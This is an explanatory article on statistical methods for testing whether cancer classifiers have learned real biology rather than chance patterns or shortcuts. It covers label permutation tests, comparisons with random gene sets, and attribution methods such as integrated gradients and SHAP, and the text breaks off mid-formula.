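# Statistical tests of whether a cancer classifier has learned biology

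## What the tests ask and the terms they use

A cancer classifier is a model that assigns a tumour sample to a class, such as a tumour type, a mutation status or a risk group. Many recent classifiers are neural networks. Developers fit a network to labelled samples instead of writing rules for it, so even an accurate network comes with no explanation of which features of the sample determine its output. In most statistical tests of whether a network has learned biology, an auditor identifies the genes or image features the network relies on, compares them with established cancer biology, and calculates the probability that a match at least that good would occur by chance.

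Suppose a network takes in the activity of 20,000 genes in a tumour and outputs the tumour's type. Such networks can be very accurate. The review *Computational models for pan-cancer classification based on multi-omics data* gives an accuracy of 98.2% for GeneCT, an older network that sorts tumours into 11 types. The developers of such a network then rank the genes by their influence on the output and report that the most important ones are known cancer genes. The question is whether this shows that the network has learned biology.

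In *Hierarchical Pooling and Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza (2026) trained a network on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the public tumour collection used for many of these classifiers. The network used 14,133 genes for two tasks, identifying the tissue a sample came from and telling tumours from normal tissue. On the second task, it was right for 99.3% of samples. The authors ranked the genes for that task, searched the literature for the top ten, and found that researchers had studied all ten in connection with cancer. Two of them, LATS1 and CTNNB1, have links to many tumour types. The evidence for RETREG3 is weaker, because the cancer research they cite for it concerns another member of the same gene family.

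How much it means that all ten genes passed the search depends on what share of all 14,133 genes would also pass, which can't be learned by searching for only ten. If half would pass, ten random genes would all pass about once in 1,000 tries. If 95% would, ten random genes would all pass 60% of the time, and the finding would be very weak evidence.

### Biology, chance and shortcuts

A cancer classifier may be accurate because it has learned the biology of the disease, or because it has found a chance pattern that separates the classes in its samples but not in other patients. Gene data are prone to such patterns because the measurements far outnumber the patients. If an analyst tests 20,000 genes unrelated to a label, each at the usual 5% threshold, about 1,000 will appear to be associated with it.

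The remaining possibility is that the model has learned a shortcut, which is a real correlation in the data that predicts the label but is not the biology its developers claim it has learned. Suppose one hospital supplied most of the kidney tumours in a collection, and its laboratory handles tissue in its own way. Traces of that handling then predict "kidney" in every sample from the hospital, including those the developers held back for testing. Unlike a chance pattern, this correlation does not fade as the collection grows, as long as the new samples come from the same places.

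Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the claim being made about the classifier. Healthy liver cells make large amounts of the protein albumin, and many liver tumours still do, so albumin is a good reason to name the liver as a tumour's origin. The same signal is a shortcut if the classifier's makers claim that it has found the genes that cause liver cancer. A shortcut can be a laboratory artefact or another property of the tumour that tends to accompany the label. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, reports that models trained on tissue images learn mixed signals because of such accompanying properties.

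One network can use all of these at once, in different proportions for different samples. A hazardous conclusion is a prediction, or a biological claim based on it, that rests on chance or on a shortcut.

### What a classifier takes in

Gene expression is the activity of a gene, which laboratories usually measure by counting the RNA copies that cells have made from it. RNA sequencing does this for all genes at once and produces a row of about 20,000 numbers for each tumour. Those numbers vary with the cancer, but also with the tissue of origin and how the sample was handled after surgery.

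Other classifiers use mutations, which are changes in the tumour's DNA. A driver mutation helps the tumour grow, while a passenger mutation does not. A network can still identify a tumour type correctly from passengers alone, because causes such as tobacco smoke and sunlight leave different patterns of them. Drivers are hard to tell from passengers even in well-known genes. Columbia University's *Turning 'Unknown' Cancer Mutations into Personalized Treatment Strategies* reports that researchers know the effects of only about 10% of the PIK3CA and TP53 mutations observed in a breast cancer cohort.

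A tissue slide is a thin, stained section of a biopsy that a pathologist examines under a microscope. Hospitals now scan slides into images of a billion pixels or more, and developers cut each image into tiles, sometimes hundreds of thousands, before a network processes it. *Multimodal integration strategies for clinical application in oncology* notes that stains vary from tile to tile. Labels usually apply to the whole slide, so the developer often cannot say which region the network should have relied on.

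### From a ranked list to a p-value

An attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to a network's output. Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza used one of the simplest, the saliency. If $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $x_i$ is the expression of gene $i$, the saliency of that gene is

$$\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

the rate at which the score moves when the gene's expression changes slightly. The features with the highest attributions, down to a stated rank or score, form the top list. Even a perfect attribution would only describe the network. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, make the point that many explanation methods describe correlations that a model has learned, which need not be biological mechanisms.

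A reference set is a curated list of genes or pathways that stands for known biology in a test. A literature search is a poor substitute, because the analyst decides what counts as a cancer gene after seeing which genes the classifier ranked highest. *Machine learning–guided multimodal profiling defines perturbed immune states* instead used the Human Protein Atlas, a public database, to check a network that separates healthy donors from cancer patients. It found that 22 of the network's top 40 genes were known prognostic markers in at least one of four cancers. With a fixed list, anyone can count the genes on it and work out how many of 40 random genes would be expected to appear on it by chance.

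That calculation needs a background, meaning all the genes that could have entered the top list (Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza call this the "reference set"). It also needs a null hypothesis, which defines what "by chance" means. The most common one treats the top list as a random draw from the background. With a list of 128 genes, a pathway of 100 genes and a background of 20,000, a random draw would contain 128 × 100 / 20,000 = 0.64 pathway genes on average. A single match would therefore be unremarkable, while 90 would be overwhelming evidence against the null hypothesis. Enrichment means that the top list contains more reference genes (here, the pathway genes) than expected under the null hypothesis.

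The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. The two answers to the ten-gene puzzle, 1 in 1,000 and 60%, are both p-values for the same result, ten out of ten, under different assumptions about the background. A p-value is neither the probability that the null hypothesis is true nor the probability that the network got its answers by luck.

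### What a small p-value rules out

A small p-value is evidence only against the version of chance in the null hypothesis. Another result from Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza shows how much that can matter. Their network pools genes into 111 clusters of roughly 128 genes each. They took the four clusters with the highest attributions and tested each for enrichment. One contained about 74 times as many genes for assembling NADH dehydrogenase, part of the cell's energy machinery, as a random draw would. The false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among results declared significant, was below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

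The null hypothesis behind that figure is that the cluster's genes were drawn at random from all protein-coding genes. But the authors built the clusters before training, by merging neighbours in STRING, a database of protein interactions. Proteins that interact tend to share a function, and the authors themselves remark that the clusters generally correspond to biological processes. A cluster like this one would therefore show the same enrichment even if the network had learned nothing. The network's contribution was to rank four of the 111 clusters at the top, so a p-value about the network would have to measure how often four clusters picked at random look as relevant to cancer as those four.

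Choosing a better null hypothesis does not help with shortcuts, because a shortcut relies on a real correlation rather than a chance pattern. A shortcut can even produce a convincing gene list. For example, a network that its makers describe as detecting a particular mutation might instead rely on cell-division genes, if tumours with the mutation also tend to grow fast. Those genes appear in many lists of genes linked to cancer, so the overlap would be large and the p-value tiny, but the network would still fail on a slow-growing tumour that has the mutation.

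### Who is harmed

Patients are most at risk from a hazardous conclusion when their hospital differs from those that supplied the training data. It may use a different scanner or stain, or see a different mix of patients. The shortcut no longer tracks the disease there, but the classifier's labels look as confident as before. İlgen and colleagues warn that in cancer genomics, a misclassified variant can change the choice of therapy.

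Uneven accuracy between groups of patients is a related but separate problem, and there is direct evidence of it. A team led by researchers at Harvard Medical School tested four pathology models on slides from 20 cancer types and found gaps in accuracy by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, according to SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers*. The senior author, Kun-Hsing Yu, attributes the errors to the models extracting demographic information from the tissue and relying on patterns linked to it.

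A laboratory can also waste money on experiments if it mistakes a top-ranked gene for a drug target when the gene only indicated which hospital or tissue a sample came from. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) warn of this waste in *Position*, after surveying 3,575 genomics papers.

### Current practice in breast cancer

*Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 studies of models that sort breast tumours into subtypes using at least two kinds of molecular data. The studies came from a literature search up to 8 September 2026. In 59 of them the model was supervised, meaning that it learned to predict labels the researchers supplied. The other 11 studies looked for new groupings.

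Of the 59 supervised studies, 25 reported a pathway analysis or some other check of biological plausibility. Two examined the selected biology in an outside data resource, and one tested the explanation itself for stability, robustness or fidelity. Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is the degree to which an attribution identifies what the network uses.

Only 22 of the 59 used an explicit attribution or feature-importance method, so at least three of the 25 plausibility checks must have started from a gene list produced some other way, perhaps by a filter applied before training. Known cancer genes on such a list may reflect the filter more than the network.

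The reviewers distinguish between claims that are easily confused. A ranked list of features describes the model. An enrichment test associates that list with annotated pathways, and replication in outside data shows whether the association holds there too. None of these alone proves a causal mechanism. By this standard, the ten-gene result from TCGA describes a network and includes an informal association, but it provides no evidence about replication.

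In 57 of the 59 supervised studies in the review, the model predicted the intrinsic subtypes of breast cancer, which the PAM50 assay assigns from the expression of 50 genes. All 57 used gene expression as input, and none reported removing the 50 genes or their close proxies. A network trained this way can partly reconstruct the assay that produced its labels. Its top-ranked genes may then include many well-known breast cancer genes and easily pass a test against random genes, even if the network has found nothing that the assay did not already contain.

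Tests on other patients were almost as rare as tests of the explanations. Only one of the 59 supervised studies tested its complete model on a second cohort. That model was Moanna, a network trained on the METABRIC breast cancer cohort and tested on TCGA. Of all 70 studies, 62 used the TCGA breast collection. If that collection contains a shortcut, dozens of networks could learn it independently, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in 48 of the 59 supervised studies and had some concerns about the other 11.

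These counts probably understate what researchers do. The reviewers recorded a check as absent or unclear when a paper did not report it, and they excluded preprints and conference papers, where much machine-learning work appears. They also covered only one disease. But the review found only one study that had tested its explanations, and even five times that number would be only five out of 59.

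An auditor who wants to do better can take the checks in this order:

1. Check that the predictions beat chance, and that the chosen genes beat random genes.
2. Get a ranked list of genes that reflects what the network uses.
3. Test the overlap between that list and known cancer genes.
4. Correct for biases that make an overlap look significant.
5. Repeat the test on control networks, which cannot have learned the biology in question because they have had no training, learned from shuffled labels or run on scrambled pathways.
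6. Test for shortcuts.
7. Combine the results into a verdict.

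## Checking that the predictions beat chance and beat random genes

A classifier has to predict better than chance before it makes sense to ask which genes it relies on. The usual check is a label permutation test, in which an auditor shuffles the labels among the patients and retrains the classifier. Shuffled labels have no connection with the tumours, so any accuracy the classifier reaches on them is due to chance. Golland and Fischl demonstrated an early version on medical scans, where the training examples are few and each has a great many features. Computational biologists were already using the test extensively by 2010, when Ojala and Garriga published *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*.

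### Shuffling the labels

The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the real labels and record how well it does on held-out samples.
2. Shuffle the labels among the samples, leaving each sample's measurements as they are.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, including the choice of genes, the tuning and the evaluation.
4. Do this $m$ times, and let $b$ be the number of shuffled runs that do at least as well as the real one.
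5. Compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

Suppose a network predicts relapse in 200 breast cancer patients, half of whom relapsed, and is right for 59% of them when they are held out. The auditor runs 999 shuffles. Most score close to 50%, but seven reach 59% or more, so $p = (7+1)/(999+1) = 0.008$. If none had reached 59%, the p-value would be 0.001, the smallest that 999 shuffles can give.

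The added ones count the real run. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so the real run is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 runs, and its chance of ranking in the top eight is 8 in 1,000.

Many analysts leave out the ones and report $b/m$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake throughout the genomics literature and in public software. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, using $b/m$ gives a significant result in 2 of every 21 datasets with no real effect, or 9.5%. The problem is worse when an analyst tests many genes at once. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene differs between the groups, and those p-values will still be zero after any correction for multiple testing.

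According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula with the added ones is exact if every shuffle gives a different labelling and none reproduces the original. Most software doesn't check for repeats, so the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too large. This error is safe, and it is noticeable only in small datasets. A more serious problem with small datasets is that they have few possible labellings. With four tumours in each of two classes there are only 70, so no number of shuffles can justify a p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014.

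### How the test goes wrong

The most common mistake in this test is to choose the genes before shuffling the labels. Suppose an analyst has 40 patients, half of whom relapsed, and 20,000 genes that are pure noise. The 50 genes most correlated with relapse will each have a correlation of about 0.46 or more by chance alone. A classifier trained on those 50 will look very accurate even on held-out patients, because the analyst used those patients' labels to choose the genes.

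If the analyst now shuffles the labels but keeps the same 50 genes, the shuffled runs will score about 50%, because those genes were chosen to fit the real labels. The p-value will be 0.001 even though the classifier has learned nothing. If the analyst instead selects 50 genes again after each shuffle, those genes will match the shuffled labels by chance, and the shuffled runs will score about as high as the real run. The p-value will then be correctly large.

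So the test can give a valid p-value even when the accuracy is inflated, provided that the shuffled runs repeat the same mistake. To correct the accuracy, the analyst has to choose genes using only the training patients' data. The same rule applies to every step that uses the labels, such as tuning the network, deciding when to stop training or picking the best of several networks. If a step ignores the labels, such as dropping genes that hardly vary, the analyst can do it once for all runs.

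Shuffling labels across hospitals causes a different problem. Phipson and Smyth state the null hypothesis that the observations are independent and come from one distribution, so any sample could equally well have had any label. This is false if hospitals differ both in how they handle tissue and in how many of their patients relapse.

Suppose two hospitals supply 80 patients each, and 70 relapse at one but only 10 at the other. A network that only recognises the hospital will be right for 140 of the 160 patients, or 87.5%. Shuffling the relapse labels across both hospitals leaves about 40 relapses at each, so recognising the hospital no longer helps and the shuffled runs score about 50%. The network therefore gets the lowest possible p-value, even though it has only detected the hospital.

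Shuffling the labels within each hospital fixes this, because one hospital keeps its 70 relapses and the other its 10. Shuffled runs can then reach 87.5% too, so the real network has to score higher to beat chance. This fails if each hospital supplied only one class, because shuffling then changes nothing. An auditor also needs to give all samples from one patient the same label in every shuffle.

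Even a correct test supports only a modest claim. With 10,000 held-out samples split evenly between two classes, an accuracy of 52% has a p-value of about 3 in 100,000, but a classifier that weak is nearly useless. A network that identifies tumour types with 98% accuracy will pass so easily that the test adds little. The test is most useful when there are few patients and the outcome is hard to predict, such as relapse, survival or response to a drug.

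This test also takes a long time with neural networks. If training takes ten minutes, 999 retrainings take almost a week. A faster version trains the network once and shuffles only the labels of the held-out patients. If ten of 20 held-out patients relapsed and the network is right about all 20, only one of 184,756 possible labellings matches its predictions. This version is valid as long as the held-out patients weren't used in training or gene selection, but it tests one trained network and not the procedure that produced it. The full version also produces networks trained on shuffled labels, whose explanations the auditor can later compare with those of the original network.

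### A formula for linear classifiers

For very simple classifiers, a formula can replace the shuffling. If a classifier uses two genes, each patient can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one gene's expression on each axis. The classifier is a straight line with the predicted relapses on one side. In *Statistical Verification of Linear Classifiers* (2025), Zhiyanov and colleagues, led from HSE University in Moscow, worked out how often such a line would appear by chance. Their null hypothesis is that both groups of patients come from the same distribution.

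Let the groups have $k$ and $l$ patients, with $k$ the smaller, and let $n = k + l$. If the groups do not differ, every way of choosing $k$ of the $n$ patients is equally likely, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways. A straight line can cut off only a few of those sets from the rest. When expression follows a normal distribution, the average number is at most $\sqrt{2}\,n$, so the chance of a perfect separation is at most $\sqrt{2}\,n / \binom{n}{k}$. To allow up to $m$ errors in each group (here $m$ counts errors, not shuffles), the bound includes the number of ways to choose the misplaced patients:

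$$P \le \sqrt{2}\,n\,\frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{l}{m}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

In *Methods for evaluating the quality of linear classifiers for microRNA sequence analysis*, Zhiyanov (2025) gives the condition $m \le (k+1)/2$ and reports that the bounds are quite accurate on synthetic normal data.

With ten patients in each group, the bound is 0.00015 for a perfect separation, 0.015 for one error per group, and 0.31 for two, which is too high to count as evidence. With larger groups, the bound stays low despite far more errors. With 30 patients in each group, a line that misplaces eight patients in each still has a bound of about 0.025, although it is right for only 73% of patients. Zhiyanov also derived a looser bound that holds for the patients' actual positions on the graph, whatever distribution they came from. For a perfect separation of ten patients from ten, this bound is 0.0015, ten times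 the bound for normal data.

These figures apply to one pair of genes that the analyst named in advance. But 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, and an analyst can search them all. About 30,000 of those pairs could separate the 20 patients perfectly by chance, at a probability of 0.00015 each. A pair found this way needs a correction for all the pairs searched or a test on new patients. Zhiyanov shows that a small set of new patients can be enough.

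The formula covers only two genes. For more, the paper gives an algorithm that keeps the patients' measurements fixed, reassigns the labels and computes how often a flat boundary would separate the groups equally well. Each added gene makes separation easier. Apart from rare coincidences in the measurements, a linear classifier with 199 genes can perfectly fit any labelling of 200 patients, so perfect accuracy on the training data is no evidence that it has learned biology. Neither the formula nor the algorithm applies to a neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, so the auditor has to go back to shuffling the labels and retraining.

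### The breast cancer recurrence models

Zhiyanov and colleagues applied their test to 570 gene-pair classifiers from an earlier search that predict whether oestrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer will return after treatment. HSE University's *Genetic Prediction of Cancer Recurrence* reports that 559 of the 570 gave results consistent with chance, and that most captured no meaningful difference between the patients.

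That is a broader claim than the paper supports. The count of 559 comes from one of four patient datasets, and the counts for the other three are 13, 180 and 267, so whether a pair looks random evidently depends heavily on the patients. Also, "consistent with chance" means only that the test could not rule out chance. In a small dataset, this will often happen even when a pair has a real but modest link to recurrence.

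The pair ELOVL5 and IGFBP6 did pass, and it passed again on patients from TCGA. Zhiyanov takes this as confirmation that the two genes have a key role in predicting recurrence. The TCGA check is weak support for that, because it used 32 patients and Zhiyanov classed them as recurrent if they died within five years, so it tested the link to early death more directly than the link to recurrence. The pair's link to outcome is unlikely to be luck, but many other pairs might predict outcome just as well, so the result does not show that these two genes are special.

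### Random genes as the comparison

To find out whether a set of genes is special, an auditor has to change the null hypothesis from "no association with the outcome" to "no better than random genes". This makes a surprisingly large difference in breast cancer.

A gene signature is a set of genes whose combined expression gives each patient a score. In hundreds of cancer studies, researchers have studied a mechanism in cells or mice, derived a signature of its activity, and shown that patients with high and low scores survive for different lengths of time. They then concluded that the mechanism matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested whether that conclusion follows from the difference in survival.

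They used 295 patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 79 of whom had died. For each signature, they calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of its genes that varies most between patients. They split the patients at the median of that score and compared survival between the two halves.

The researchers began with three signatures that have no plausible connection with breast cancer. One records the effect on blood cells of laughing after a meal, another distinguishes skin cells from different parts of the body, and the third comes from the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three were significantly associated with survival, as were 67% of 1,890 signatures from a public database covering all of biomedicine. Because that database might over-represent cancer genes, the researchers then replaced each signature with the same number of randomly chosen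 genes. Of these random sets, 77% were significantly associated with survival, and 30% had p-values below 0.00001.

Larger random gene sets were more likely to be associated with survival. At the 5% threshold, 26% of single genes were associated with survival, compared with over 90% of random sets of more than 100 genes. At the sizes of the two largest published signatures, 714 and 1,345 genes, all 1,000 random sets tested were significant.

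The main comparison tested 47 published breast cancer signatures, each against 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the 47, 42 were associated with survival, so the original findings were mostly real. But 11 did worse than the median random set, and only 18 did better than at least 95% of the random sets. The abstract reports 28 failures in this last comparison, although 18 successes out of 47 would leave 29.

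The p-value for this kind of test comes from the same formula as before, with $b$ as the number of random gene sets that do at least as well as the signature. *Ion Channel Gene Expression in Lung Adenocarcinoma* used this test to compare a lung cancer signature with 1,000 random ones of the same size, and found p-values of 0.014 for overall survival and 0.047 for survival without recurrence. Both are below 0.05, though the second would not be significant after a correction for running two tests.

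### Why random genes predict survival

Venet and colleagues traced the effect to proliferation, the rate at which the tumour's cells divide. Fast-growing breast tumours tend to have worse outcomes, and a dividing cell changes the activity of thousands of genes. To measure proliferation, the team started with PCNA, a protein that surrounds DNA while the cell copies it. They picked the 131 genes, out of 13,077, whose expression rose and fell most closely with PCNA's across 36 types of normal tissue. Their proliferation index, called meta-PCNA, is the median expression of these genes.

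In the Dutch patients, 58% of all measured genes were significantly correlated with the index. A random set of 100 genes will therefore contain dozens that carry some information about proliferation, and combining them reduces the noise. If each gene had a correlation of only 0.2 with proliferation and were otherwise independent noise, the average of 100 genes would have a correlation of about 0.9.

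Removing from each gene the part of its expression that the proliferation index could predict greatly weakened the link between the published signatures and survival, with a few exceptions. Any procedure that damages the data might have done the same, so the adjustment was repeated with the index shuffled among the patients. The signatures then kept their link to survival, which is good evidence that proliferation was responsible for it.

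Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature is a simpler remedy, but it does not remove the proliferation signal. Several earlier groups had done this and concluded that the remaining genes were independent of proliferation. Venet and colleagues tried it on a signature of embryonic stem cells and found the remaining genes still far more correlated with the index than genes in general. Because proliferation affects more than half of all genes, a list can carry a strong proliferation signal without containing any known cell-division gene.

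### Objections and later evidence

A paper defending a breast cancer signature, *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, raises several objections to this work. The three unrelated signatures had weak effects, with hazard ratios of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8. A hazard ratio of 2 means that patients in one group die at twice the rate of those in the other. Venet and colleagues also counted an association in either direction as a success, whereas a biological signature predicts which group will do worse. Requiring the right direction would halve the number of random successes. Finally, they tested the three signatures on only one set of patients, while a signature with a real biological basis should predict outcome in several.

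The point about direction is correct but changes little, because halving 77% leaves about 38%, and chance would give 2.5%. Venet and colleagues also repeated their main comparisons in a second cohort with about 30% more patients. The associations were weaker there, but the published signatures did no better against random ones than they had in the Dutch cohort. Only 29% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets for overall survival, compared with 40% in the Dutch cohort.

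Requiring several cohorts is still worthwhile, and it made a clear difference in pancreatic cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports testing more than 5 million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 were significantly associated with outcome in each of three cohorts, but none remained so in a fourth. Replication removes gene sets that predict outcome by luck, but not random sets that track something real, such as proliferation, which is present in every cohort.

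In the most thorough replication, *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, Shimoni (2018) applied the method to 34 TCGA datasets. For each dataset, he drew 5,000 random sets of 64 genes and counted how many were associated with survival. If random genes carried no information, the share would be about 5%. The share was significantly higher in 17 datasets, lower in seven, and close to 5% in the other ten. The table gives some of his results before and after he removed the proliferation signal using Venet and colleagues' method.

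| TCGA dataset | Random sets associated with survival | After adjusting for proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, clear cell | 82% | 68% |
| Brain, low-grade glioma | 80% | 66% |
| Pancreas | 43% | 6% |
| Liver | 34% | 4% |
| Breast | 21% | 14% |
| Ovary | 4% | 4% |

These results confirm the effect but correct two parts of the original account. First, the 90% figure is specific to the Dutch cohort and to large gene sets. The excess in the TCGA breast data is real but much smaller. Second, proliferation does not generally explain the excess. Adjusting for it removed the excess completely in only two of the 17 datasets, pancreas and liver, and not in breast cancer, where Venet and colleagues had found the adjustment very effective.

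Shimoni proposes instead that many datasets mix several diseases. If two subtypes of a cancer differ in a large share of their genes, almost any random set will tell them apart, and if they also differ in survival, the random set will predict survival. The clearest example is brain tumours, where random sets were significant 7% of the time in glioblastoma, which is usually fatal quickly, 80% of the time in low-grade glioma, and 99% of the time when he pooled the two. Mixed subtypes can also explain the seven datasets with too few significant results, because random genes there may keep separating subtypes that have similar survival.

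In breast cancer the evidence for this is good. Within each of the five PAM50 subtypes, between 3.6% and 7.4% of random gene sets were significant, close to the share expected by chance. Some of the drop was inevitable, because associations are harder to detect in smaller groups. Shimoni checked this across all the datasets by comparing clusters of similar tumours with random groups of the same sizes. The excess or deficit of significant random sets disappeared in 65 of 106 clusters but in only 32 of the random groups. Subtypes therefore explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

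The share of random gene sets that predict survival ranges from nearly zero to 99%. An auditor therefore can't rely on a published figure and has to measure the share in the same patients used to test the classifier, preferably within each subtype.

### Useful without a mechanism

These signatures can still help doctors identify patients at high risk, even if they don't reveal why those patients are at risk. Venet and colleagues state that their results have no bearing on clinical value, and Ng, Weigelt, Grigoriadis and colleagues (2012), in *Prognostic signatures in breast cancer*, make the same distinction. A signature that predicts risk by measuring proliferation is measuring something that matters to the patient, but its accuracy is not evidence for a different mechanism, such as stem cells or wound healing.

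Frank Emmert-Streib's group in Finland analyzed 80 established signatures for breast and prostate cancer (Tampere University, *Genomic biomarkers do not provide any biological understanding of cancer*, 2021). The signatures predicted outcome successfully, but the group concluded that they had no sensible biological meaning. Emmert-Streib suggests that this may be a general property of explainable models.

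Some signatures do contain specific information, and comparing them with random genes is a way to find them. In the Dutch cohort, 18 of the 47 published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets. Venet and colleagues also point to immune genes, which improve predictions in some types of breast tumour beyond what proliferation and the standard clinical markers provide.

The comparison also works for neural networks. In Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza's network for telling tumours from normal tissue, the ten top-ranked genes all had some link to cancer in the literature. An auditor could retrain the network on those ten genes alone, then on 999 random sets of ten from the same 14,133 genes, ideally matched for expression level. If 300 of the random sets did at least as well, the p-value would be 0.301, and the ten genes would be interchangeable with many other sets, however accurate the network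 was. The auditor would have to rank the genes using only training samples, because using the held-out samples would give the top ten an advantage that the random sets lack.

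## Getting a ranked list of genes that reflects the network

The comparison with random genes assumes the auditor already has a ranking of the genes. Producing one is difficult because a network combines thousands of genes at once, and there are several reasonable ways to divide the credit for a prediction among them. If the ranking does not reflect the network, a match between the ranking and cancer biology is weak evidence of what the network learned.

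### Dividing the credit for one prediction

Saliency, the rate at which a class score changes with a gene's expression, takes no account of how strongly the patient expresses the gene. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Both methods use only the slope at the patient's own measurements, so they miss genes whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a network's score for kidney cancer is the expression of gene A plus that of gene B, capped at 3. If a patient has A = 3 and B = 1, the sum is 4, so a small change in either gene leaves the score at 3. Saliency and gradient times input are therefore zero for both genes, although the score depends only on these two genes.

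Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, which is a reference sample $x'$, and moving in a straight line to the patient's sample $x$. Each gene's attribution is its average slope along the way, multiplied by how far its expression moved. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, give the formula as

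$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x' + \alpha(x-x')} d\alpha.$$

In the example, let both genes be 0 in the baseline. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the patient, A is $3\alpha$ and B is $\alpha$, so their sum is $4\alpha$. The slope is 1 until the sum reaches 3, at $\alpha = 0.75$, and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 0.75 for both genes, and the attributions are 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 for A and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 for B. They add up to 3, the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

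The result depends on the baseline. If the auditor uses an average healthy kidney with A = 2 and B = 0, each gene rises by 1 from the baseline to the patient, and the score reaches its ceiling halfway. Each gene then gets 0.5, whereas with the other baseline A got three times as much as B. Both results are correct, but they explain the patient's score relative to different baselines. The healthy baseline is better for testing the claim that the network has learned what distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue.

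Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A gene's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score when the genes switch from their baseline values to the patient's values one at a time, over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ genes, and $v(T)$ is the score when only the genes in $T$ have switched, the value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

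Two genes can be switched from the zero baseline in only two orders. If A switches first, it raises the score from 0 to 3 and B adds nothing. If B switches first, it adds 1 and A adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore give three different results, even for a two-gene network with a known formula.

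Thousands of genes can be ordered in far too many ways to compute them all, so software packages approximate the values, usually under the name SHAP. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* (Zuo, Yang and Zhao, 2026) tested two such approximations. GradientSHAP averages gradients over reference samples from the training data. DeepSHAP passes the difference between a patient and the reference samples back through the network, layer by layer.

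### From patients to one list per cancer type

All these scores are for a single patient. In a later comparison of gene rankings, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, combined them into one score per gene for each cancer type $c$:

$$\phi_g^{(c)} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n=1}^{N_c}\frac{|\phi_g(x_n)|}{\lVert\phi(x_n)\rVert}.$$

The sum runs over the $N_c$ training patients of that type whom the network classified correctly. Dividing by $\lVert\phi(x_n)\rVert$, the overall size of a patient's attributions, keeps a few patients with very large scores from dominating the list.

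Taking absolute values before averaging can change the order of the genes. Suppose one gene raises the score by 0.4 in half of the patients and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half. Its average is 0.4 with absolute values and 0 without them. Absolute values are right for measuring how much a network uses a gene, but they hide whether high expression counts for or against the diagnosis. They also rank noisy genes higher, because random positive and negative scores no longer cancel out.

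Averaging over all patients at once can hide the genes that matter for rare cancers. In the 2023 work, the smallest of 33 cancer types had 36 patients out of 9,680, so a gene that mattered only for that type would keep less than 0.4% of its score in the average. Bontonou and colleagues found that genes chosen separately for each cancer type were more informative than genes chosen from a pooled average.

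Some researchers also combine scores across genes. *HallmarkGraph*, a classifier of tumour subtypes, ranks genes by absolute SHAP value, then averages those values within each hallmark of cancer (a group of genes behind one capability that tumours acquire).

### Checking that the list is stable

Before comparing a ranked gene list with known biology, an auditor should check that the list is stable. If retraining the network from different random starting weights changes the list, a match between one version and known cancer genes may be luck. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* names two other sources of variation: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and the random sampling of training batches. The auditor should also vary the attribution method and the split between training and test patients.

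The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two top-100 lists share 60 genes, they contain 140 different genes in total, and their Jaccard index is 60/140 = 0.43. An index below 0.5 can therefore mean that the lists share more than half their genes. The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of candidate genes. Two random lists of 100 genes share fewer than one gene on average if they are drawn from 14,000 candidates, but ten if they are drawn from 1,000.

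The Kuncheva index corrects for this. For two lists of $k$ genes from $n$ candidates that share $r$ genes, it is

$$\frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n},$$

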